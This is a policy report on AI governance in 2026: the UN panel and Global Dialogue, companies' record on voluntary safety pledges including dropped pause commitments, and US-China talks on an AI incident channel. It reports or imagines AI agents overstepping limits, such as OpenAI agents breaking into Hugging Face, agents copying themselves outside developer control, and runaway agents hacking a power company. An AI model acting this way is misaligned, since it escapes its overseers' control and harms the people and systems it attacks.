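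This is strong language for a document that scientists from every region of the world broadly agreed on. But catastrophe is a small part of the report. Half of its eight main findings concern who builds AI, who can use it and what they need to benefit from it. The General Assembly also excluded military uses of AI from the panel's mandate, so the panel cannot examine state programmes to make chemical and biological weapons, or whether one country's lead in AI might provoke another to attack.

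The panel says governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Its own timetable illustrates the problem. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two weeks after the preliminary report came out, and the first full report is due in 2027. The panel plans shorter briefs in between, but the three topics Tanner and colleagues list are the environment, child safety and how well existing rules work.

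### What governments asked for in Geneva

The first session of the Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. The two diplomats who chaired the meeting wrote a summary of where views seemed to converge, but participants did not negotiate an agreement.

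The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four such areas: AI's promise for development, the need to narrow the gaps between countries, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for international cooperation. None is about preventing a catastrophe, although one of the main sessions was on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Some civil society groups had asked for the summary to include red lines, such as a ban on AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on AI*.

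The consultations before the meeting help explain this. Organisations and governments sent more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that only governments gave first priority to capacity-building, meaning help with computing power, data, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first.

This result shows that governments want help with AI more than other groups do, but it reveals little about how many governments fear a catastrophe, because the question was crude. The OECD (2026), a club of mostly rich countries, published its own answers, which show that the form asked respondents to pick up to four priorities from a list. If 80 out of 100 governments ticked capacity-building and 75 ticked safety, capacity-building would come first even though three-quarters of governments had chosen safety.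 The safety option also covered "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" in general, so a group that ticked it may have been thinking of scams or chatbots that harm children.

The leading powers wanted different things from the talks. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser sent by the United States, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. China sides with developing countries at the UN. When the General Assembly voted on the panel, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for international frameworks that guaranteed developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance.

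The United States and China are also forming separate groups of countries. In June 2026, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body proposed by China that will probably be based in Shanghai. At a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, speakers noted that the organization had no Western members and few African ones, and thought it offered more show than commitment. Several participants worried that the two projects would split global discussion of AI into blocs.

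Some of the same participants welcomed the Geneva session as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global AI governance, and thought the scientific panel had moved the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety. Others found the discussion too abstract. A second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, after which the Dialogue's current mandate runs out.

### Does a wide forum dilute the subject?

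People who want a small forum can argue that the danger comes mainly from two countries. The UN panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Their two governments could therefore restrain most frontier development. Including the other 191 UN members would add their priorities to the agenda. Most of them could not afford to build frontier AI and have more immediate worries than losing control of it. *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from the South Centre, which speaks for developing countries, asked in Geneva for finance and measurable progress in using AI for development. This request is reasonable, but meeting it would not make frontier AI less dangerous.

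The reply is that people outside the United States and China have the most to lose. The two countries have about a fifth of the world's population, so if a global catastrophe killed people everywhere at the same rate, about four in five of the dead would be from other countries. An American government that cared only about Americans would count only about 4% of the deaths when deciding how much risk to accept. Other governments have good reason to object, and rules they helped write would have more legitimacy than rules the two leaders settled between themselves.

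Countries that object may still have little influence. Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, argued in New Delhi that middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier developers of their own, could pool their resources and use access to their markets as leverage. Suppose a safety requirement would cost a developer $1 billion a year, and the developer makes $200 million a year in profit in each of ten countries. If one country imposes the requirement, the developer would lose less by leaving than by complying. If all ten impose it, leaving would cost the developer $2 billion a year, so it would do better to comply.

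Each of the ten would have to be willing to go without the developer's models, and each would be tempted to make a separate deal. Many of the countries that have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, already want reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models, according to Tanner and colleagues. A country that fears losing access cannot easily threaten to refuse it. The EU has the best chance of using its market this way because its members already act together, but in 2026 it postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI by 16 months.

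Middle powers also need people who can tell whether a model is safe. The UN panel says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. At the New Delhi session, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo compared the task to aviation, where regulators set the distance between aircraft only after long research and simulation. Malaysia's minister, Gobind Singh Deo, who has promoted a safety network for South-East Asia, warned that standards do nothing without an agency that can enforce them. Some capacity-building therefore contributes directly to safety. Training a regulator to test models would help with market pressure, though a subsidised data centre probably would not.

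How many countries a forum should include depends on the precaution. Limiting the largest training runs requires the consent of very few governments, and waiting for the rest would waste time. Screening synthetic DNA orders requires the consent of nearly all governments. A treaty on the weights of dangerous models would also need wide membership once many countries could train such models.

Rich countries could help to win others over by offering capacity-building in return for safety rules, much as the ozone treaty's fund helped to win over poorer countries. In Geneva, governments asked for this help, but there was no agreement on restraint that they could join in exchange. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe doubted that the UN would achieve much of substance unless Washington and Beijing cooperated on specific problems.

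## Have AI companies kept the promises they made?

AI companies have made three main sets of promises to governments since 2023, and have mostly kept their promises to run tests and publish documents. The promise that matters most for catastrophic risk was to stop if they could not make a model safe, but four of the leading developers have since weakened or dropped it.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
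|---|---|---|---|
| Who promised | 16 companies, in three rounds | 16 companies, later 20 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| Main promises | Test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights, label AI-made content | Publish a safety policy, and hold back any model whose risks stay too high | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |
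| Deadline | None | February 2025 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody | Auditors whom each company hires |

### What companies could show for the 2023 promises

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. The companies promised to start immediately and continue until laws covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

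Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. On average, companies had public evidence for 53% of what they had promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

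| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the dangers listed in the commitment | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

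Companies did best on promises that already served their interests. For example, every company reported what its model could do, which also helps advertise the model. They did worst on securing model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that cannot be right, because none of the other five companies met more than two of the three criteria.) Poor security matters because someone who steals a dangerous model's weights can ignore any limits its developer has set.

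These scores measure disclosure rather than compliance. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, and it may have good reasons to say nothing. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information. Some scores are also too generous. Labelling AI-made pictures and sound had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made neither got full marks. So the true rate of compliance could be higher or lower than 53%.

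Developers were late to keep another promise from 2023. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four had agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the British institute this access. By the end of that year, the institute had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

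### Who published a safety policy after Seoul

Companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, including Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each promised to publish a policy by the Paris summit in February 2025 explaining how it would measure severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough.

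Four more companies had signed by the time of the Paris summit, which made 20. The evaluator METR counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine leading companies, shows that some signatories still had none by June 2026:

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Has published a safety policy | Overall grade, July 2026 |
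|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |

Signing seems to make little difference by itself. The two companies that signed but never published a policy, Z.ai and Mistral, averaged 0.6 out of 4.3, compared with 0.7 for the two that never signed.

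Seven outside experts gave these grades, based mostly on public documents. They graded companies on their safety practices, a harder test than whether they kept their promises, so OpenAI's C is compatible with its 83% from Wang and colleagues. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. But the institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and several panel members share its worries, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls. That may explain part of Mistral's grade, but the company also has no safety policy.

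Even companies that published a policy have disputed records. xAI met the deadline with a draft that did not cover its existing models, missed its own date for revising it, and finished it in August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model three weeks later, too late to be of much use to anyone who wanted to object to the release. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google said that it had kept them and had labelled the early release experimental. Both positions are defensible, because companies promised in Seoul to be open about their safety work but set no deadline for reports.

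### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a stronger version of the Seoul promise eight months before the summit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

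The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards that its policy required. But eight days before the release, the company had narrowed the list of attackers that its security had to withstand.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Firstpost quotes the company's explanation that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced a safety roadmap and risk reports with outside reviewers, and has an appendix on commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over them.

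This is the problem of one-sided restraint from the example of the two developers, where a developer that holds back alone loses points and makes nobody safer. Anthropic's reasoning is sound if its models add little to a danger that its rivals would create anyway. The condition about a significant lead also makes sense, because a company that is far ahead creates dangers that would not otherwise exist yet, and it can wait without falling behind.

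Under the condition, Anthropic's pledge to pause no longer applies when the race is close, which is when it would be most valuable. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leading team that knows its rivals' capabilities takes more risk the narrower its lead.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. They saw little reason for other labs to make such a pledge if Anthropic, which had emphasized safety more than its rivals, could not keep its own.

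Withdrawing a promise openly is better than quietly breaking it, and Anthropic had said from the start that it would update its policy regularly. But a rival deciding whether to hold back needs a promise that will be kept under competitive pressure, and this one lasted 29 months. Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy that took effect by the end of May. Those changes did not necessarily weaken it, but they make it harder for outsiders to know what the company has promised.

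The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some of the four had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. Their support depends on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others can verify. None of the three has offered to stop first or defined what would trigger a pause.

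A promise to stop if others stop has some value. A cooperative player in an assurance game would make it, and a company that makes it lets its rivals know they would not be stopping alone. But if every company waits for the others to stop and none can check what the others are doing, they can all keep racing without breaking their promises.

### The accord of September 2026

The accord that executives of six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 avoids this problem by asking for less. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describes four layers of control:

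- internal controls that watch for dangerous capabilities and keep models from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

Companies are supposed to fix any problems these layers uncover, but none of the layers requires a company to stop training or withhold a model, however bad the audit findings are.

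Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Dario Amodei calls it only "a start", while David Sacks credits Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither creates a common, government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and meet the accord's terms with an easy audit.

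The accord originally had no dates. CNA reports that at the meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that date. It is too early to say whether they have kept these promises, and outsiders may struggle to tell later because the agreed steps do not include publishing the auditors' findings.

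The government's own checks are not very open either. In a letter of 9 September, a coalition organised by the campaign group ARI (2026) urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which officials review frontier models before release. While the framework is confidential, outsiders cannot tell what companies have agreed to or whether they have done it.

### Promises that became law

Even a broken promise can be useful, because outsiders can point to it. Wang and colleagues relied on written commitments for their scoring, and parliamentarians criticised Google for breaking one. Promises can also give lawmakers a starting point. GovAI reports that company safety policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers can more easily require a practice of every developer when the leading ones already say they follow it.

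The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign but still has to obey the rules.

Laws can require companies to report incidents when their own policies don't. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The European code requires reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will require them within 72 hours. But like California's law, it makes a loss of control reportable only if it kills or injures someone, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported in either state.

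Lawmakers have mostly turned the promises to disclose information into requirements, but have been more reluctant to do the same with the promise to stop if a model's risks are unacceptable. The European code comes closest to requiring this, since signatories may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but each company proposes its own criteria for judging them. California dropped a proposed ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

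Lawmakers are also starting to regulate outside audits, which the accord leaves to the companies. Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois now requires safety audits, and that California passed laws in October 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would set similar requirements nationwide.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, so they could not tell how much the promises had changed the companies' behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, and the researchers suspect that the first group scored higher because its practices fitted the commitments better.

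Researchers could test this by applying the same 30 questions to what the companies had published by June 2023, and to companies that never signed. If, for example, signatories' scores rose from 50% to 70% while the others' rose from 30% to 45%, the promises could account for at most about 5 of the 20 points, because companies that promised nothing improved by 15. Even 5 might be too many, since companies that already plan to improve have more reason to sign.

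The timing of the Seoul policies is better evidence. About half of the 12 companies that METR counted published theirs in the weeks around the Paris summit, the deadline they had been given nine months earlier. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the promise and its deadline probably caused several companies to write a policy. It does not show that the policies changed how any company trained or released a model.

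To show that a promise changed what a company did, researchers would need cases in which keeping it put the company at a disadvantage. The best evidence would be internal records showing that managers had a model ready to sell but held it back because it had crossed a threshold in their policy. Whistleblowers, courts or auditors could reveal such records. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 are the closest public example, but the company might have added them even without a promise, to avoid being blamed for a biological attack.

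The events of 2026 suggest that promises have mattered less than incidents and self-interest. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, yet it kept Mythos from general release, released a safeguarded successor to the public in June, and later delayed a large training run. Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, said in July that companies were planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. Two months later OpenAI shelved a model that had failed its internal tests. Neither company was keeping a promise to its rivals. Still, the pledges may have helped less visibly, because a company that has spent years writing thresholds and tests is better prepared to notice when it should stop.

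The accord will provide another test of whether promises change what companies do, because some companies did not sign it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If the six signatories have outside auditors by February 2027 and comparable companies do not, the accord probably made some difference, but if both groups have auditors, the new state laws are a more likely cause.

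## What have talks between the United States and China produced?

The United States and China have agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, promised to set up a channel for AI incidents, and started an official dialogue to replace one that lapsed. Neither has accepted a limit on the AI it develops.

### From Geneva to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and envoys met in Geneva for a day in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the delegations differed because China saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much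 as it had seen talks on climate, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest.

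In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their official accounts of the meeting. It probably didn't require either government to change its plans, because neither was known to be planning to let a computer launch its missiles. They also didn't say what control requires, and an officer who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is in control only formally. The statement's main value may be that a future leader who wanted to automate the decision would have to renounce it publicly or break it in secret.

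Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the US presidency changed hands, and describes the understanding reached in Lima as the only concrete one on AI between the two countries before the new talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue, while the technology advanced and incidents multiplied.

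### Three summits in 2026

By the time President Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, expected Chinese models to catch up soon. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had already warned that AI could help people attack American banks, which may partly explain why a finance minister now leads the talks.

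Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue on AI between their governments, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). They understood the summit as a whole quite differently. Liu compared the two official accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) and found that Washington advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine, though both used the word "stability".

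Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng set up the dialogue in September, during trade talks in New York and Washington. They held a first session there, the Chinese commerce ministry says in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi then came to the White House, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
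| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on AI |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | By November | In November |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI-related incidents" |
| Global rules for AI | Rejects global governance | Wants the UN to be the main channel |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which Trump prefers. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only the old term. The choice may matter, because a wave of fraud using faked voices would be an AI-related incident but would hardly count as a superintelligence one. Officials who have to decide quickly whether to send a warning will need a clearer definition than either term provides.

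Neither the United States nor China has defined what counts as an incident for the AI incident channel they agreed to. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but that the White House did not define an incident when it announced the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what kind of notification each side would give the other.

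On 10 November, shortly before the third summit, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier suggested topics such as how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and what to do if terrorists gain the ability to make biological weapons.

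Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He had said much the same at the White House in September. Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

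This can be consistent with the president's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", which VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes. He could reject rules written by nearly 200 governments but accept rules he had agreed with one. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, took roughly that position in September, when he supported dialogue on condition that it did not drift towards global governance.

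### An understanding that only one side has described

Bessent also said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. If so, their agreement went much further than Biden and Xi's statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

It is hard to tell what Trump and Xi agreed. In the television interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent spoke both of "any military decisions that SI makes" and of "major military actions". A ship's defences may have to fire at an incoming missile within seconds, without waiting for an officer. That would break a rule requiring human involvement in any military decision made by AI, but probably not one covering only major actions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether approving a whole operation would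 be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike.

According to VOA, no written statement from the summit contains the understanding that Bessent reported. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A broad rule would therefore require the army to give something up. This makes the understanding more valuable if it exists, but it also makes it less likely that Xi meant exactly what Bessent reported. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

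It is also unclear whether the session promised for November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the presidents did discuss AI, but press reports of the summit do not mention a separate session or any use or testing of the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that just after the summit, the United States had still not published its own account of the talks.

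Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They have a lot else to settle there, including tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

### New chip rules, three days before the summit

The friendliest meeting of the year took place during a dispute over chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers, which they had been renting in data centres abroad. Trump later said he wanted China to have only "older chips" and would accept selling it none. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

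The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury therefore helped to write the latest attempt to hold China back while its head, Bessent, leads the dialogue on shared risks. Bessent sees no contradiction, arguing that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead, and that both sides can still agree to keep people in charge of their weapons.

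In the earlier example of two developers, chip controls could make the race more or less dangerous. They are a sign that the United States intends to win, so Chinese officials have less reason to expect American restraint. But the controls could also widen the American lead, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a developer that is further ahead takes fewer risks. This benefit depends on the United States using its lead to be careful.

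Neither government has offered to slow AI development. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. In November he told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins." Xi has been more cautious and has spoken of keeping AI under human control, but that does not commit him to building it more slowly.

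### Words, channels and limits

| Result | Kind | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva meeting, May 2024 | Channel | It lapsed |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Words about conduct | Definitions and checks |
| Agreement to hold a dialogue, May 2026 | Words | The dialogue itself, until September |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Channel | Any public sign of a second session |
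| Channel for incidents, September 2026 | Promised channel | A definition of an incident, and evidence that it works |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Words about conduct, from one side | A text, definitions and checks |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Words | Everything else |

The firmest limit on AI in either country during these months was the rule on remote access to chips, which the United States imposed on China without its agreement.

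The three summits achieved something, because channels between the two governments can reduce some dangers without limiting anyone's research. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthroughs in September but valued the working groups, which might stop disputes from escalating. The governments also agreed that month to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

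### What a hotline can do

People have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed an agreement on a direct link in June 1963, and the link was working by the end of August. It carried text between teleprinters rather than voice, because leaders might mishear each other or say something rash on the phone, while a written message gave translators and advisers time to work.

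The Soviet Union first used the hotline in June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war, so President Johnson used the hotline to explain where they were going and why. Nobody can know what would have happened without that message, but a hotline is meant to let one side explain a frightening action before the other misreads it.

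An AI incident could easily cause the same kind of confusion. Suppose that AI agents break into an American power company, and investigators trace them to a data centre in China. Before hearing from Beijing, officials in Washington think there is a 30% chance that the Chinese government ordered the attack, and a 70% chance that a Chinese developer lost control of its agents. They also have some idea of how Beijing would respond in each case:

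| Beijing's response | Chance if it was an accident | Chance if Beijing ordered it | Washington's new estimate that Beijing ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 10% | 40% | 63% |
| Says only that it was an accident | 30% | 55% | 44% |
| Says so and helps to stop the agents | 60% | 5% | 3% |

In this example, a bare assurance that it was an accident makes Washington more suspicious, because an innocent government would probably have offered help as well. An attacker could give the same assurance just as easily. Details that let the power company shut the agents out are much more convincing, since an attacker would ruin its own operation by sending them. The two governments should therefore work out in advance what technical information they would send and who would be allowed to send it.

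The channel could also limit the damage directly, because a developer knows things about its own agents that a victim in another country would take days to work out. But a government cannot pass on a warning until it receives one, so a delay at the laboratory or among officials in either country would hold up the warning. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face about a week after it happened.

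In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union made their hotline more useful by agreeing which events to report to each other. They promised immediate notice of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and of unidentified objects on their missile warning systems, and advance notice of missile launches towards the other's territory. A similar agreement on AI could list, for example, agents that copy themselves outside a developer's control, thefts of model weights, and attacks above a certain size on power or payment systems. Officials would then have less room to argue during an emergency about whether they had to report it.

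Even a clear notice can fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket that Russian radar operators took for a possible American missile. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks before, but nobody had told the radar crew. President Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before the operators worked out that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

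### When nobody picks up

Washington's record with Beijing is much less encouraging than its record with Moscow. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane over the South China Sea. The fighter pilot died and the damaged American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. The American ambassador spent hours trying to find a senior Chinese official who would take his call.

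The two defence ministries agreed to set up a direct telephone link in 2008, but contact remained unreliable. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy for President Biden, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had tried a hotline to Beijing, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022 China cancelled several kinds of military talks because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. The two sides did not agree to resume high-level military contact until that November.

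Two common explanations are probably both partly right. Chinese officials see crisis lines as a seat belt for a reckless driver, because the lines make it less dangerous for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China. Officials below the top leadership may also be afraid to say anything before the Party has decided what happened, which can take days.

The objection about reckless driving applies less to AI accidents, because a warning about runaway agents would help China as much as the United States and would not make American patrols easier. But the fear of speaking too soon applies just as much, because a Chinese official would have to admit that a Chinese company had lost control of its model, possibly before anyone had told Xi. American companies also have reasons to delay, including lawsuits and their share prices.

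A channel that nobody answers can do harm if Washington expects an answer. In the table above, silence more than doubles the estimated probability that Beijing ordered the attack. But if Beijing stays silent 80% of the time whether or not it is guilty, silence is not evidence either way and the estimate stays at 30%. Frequent tests would help officials tell a refusal from a technical fault. The operators of the Moscow link sent each other test messages every hour, and Washington and Beijing could do the same at hardly any cost.

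### What rivals can safely discuss

Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum and colleagues compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in the original languages for *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including concerns about unreliable or opaque systems, the value of involving many groups in governance, and the use of AI to improve safety.

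This is a sensible way to choose an agenda, because officials can discuss a subject more easily once their own government has endorsed it in writing. But people mean different things by words such as "transparency". A Chinese regulator may want to see how an app recommends news, while an American researcher may want to understand how a model reasons. The two governments could also share concerns about reliability and still disagree about the chance of catastrophe. The Safe AI Forum runs such dialogues itself, so it has an interest in finding them promising.

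Joint research on AI safety could backfire even when both countries share the concern behind it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) warn that it could speed up dangerous capabilities everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or let someone do harm, such as by hiding a flaw in shared software. They judge research on verification and on shared protocols to be among the more suitable areas, and are warier of shared infrastructure and of joint tests of what models can do.

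Their reasoning fits how such work is done. Protocols are mostly procedures, such as how to report an incident or what to record during a test, and a rival can learn them without getting better at building models. But a serious test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous questions and answers, and a rival can learn from it both how to get the most out of a model and how good that model is.

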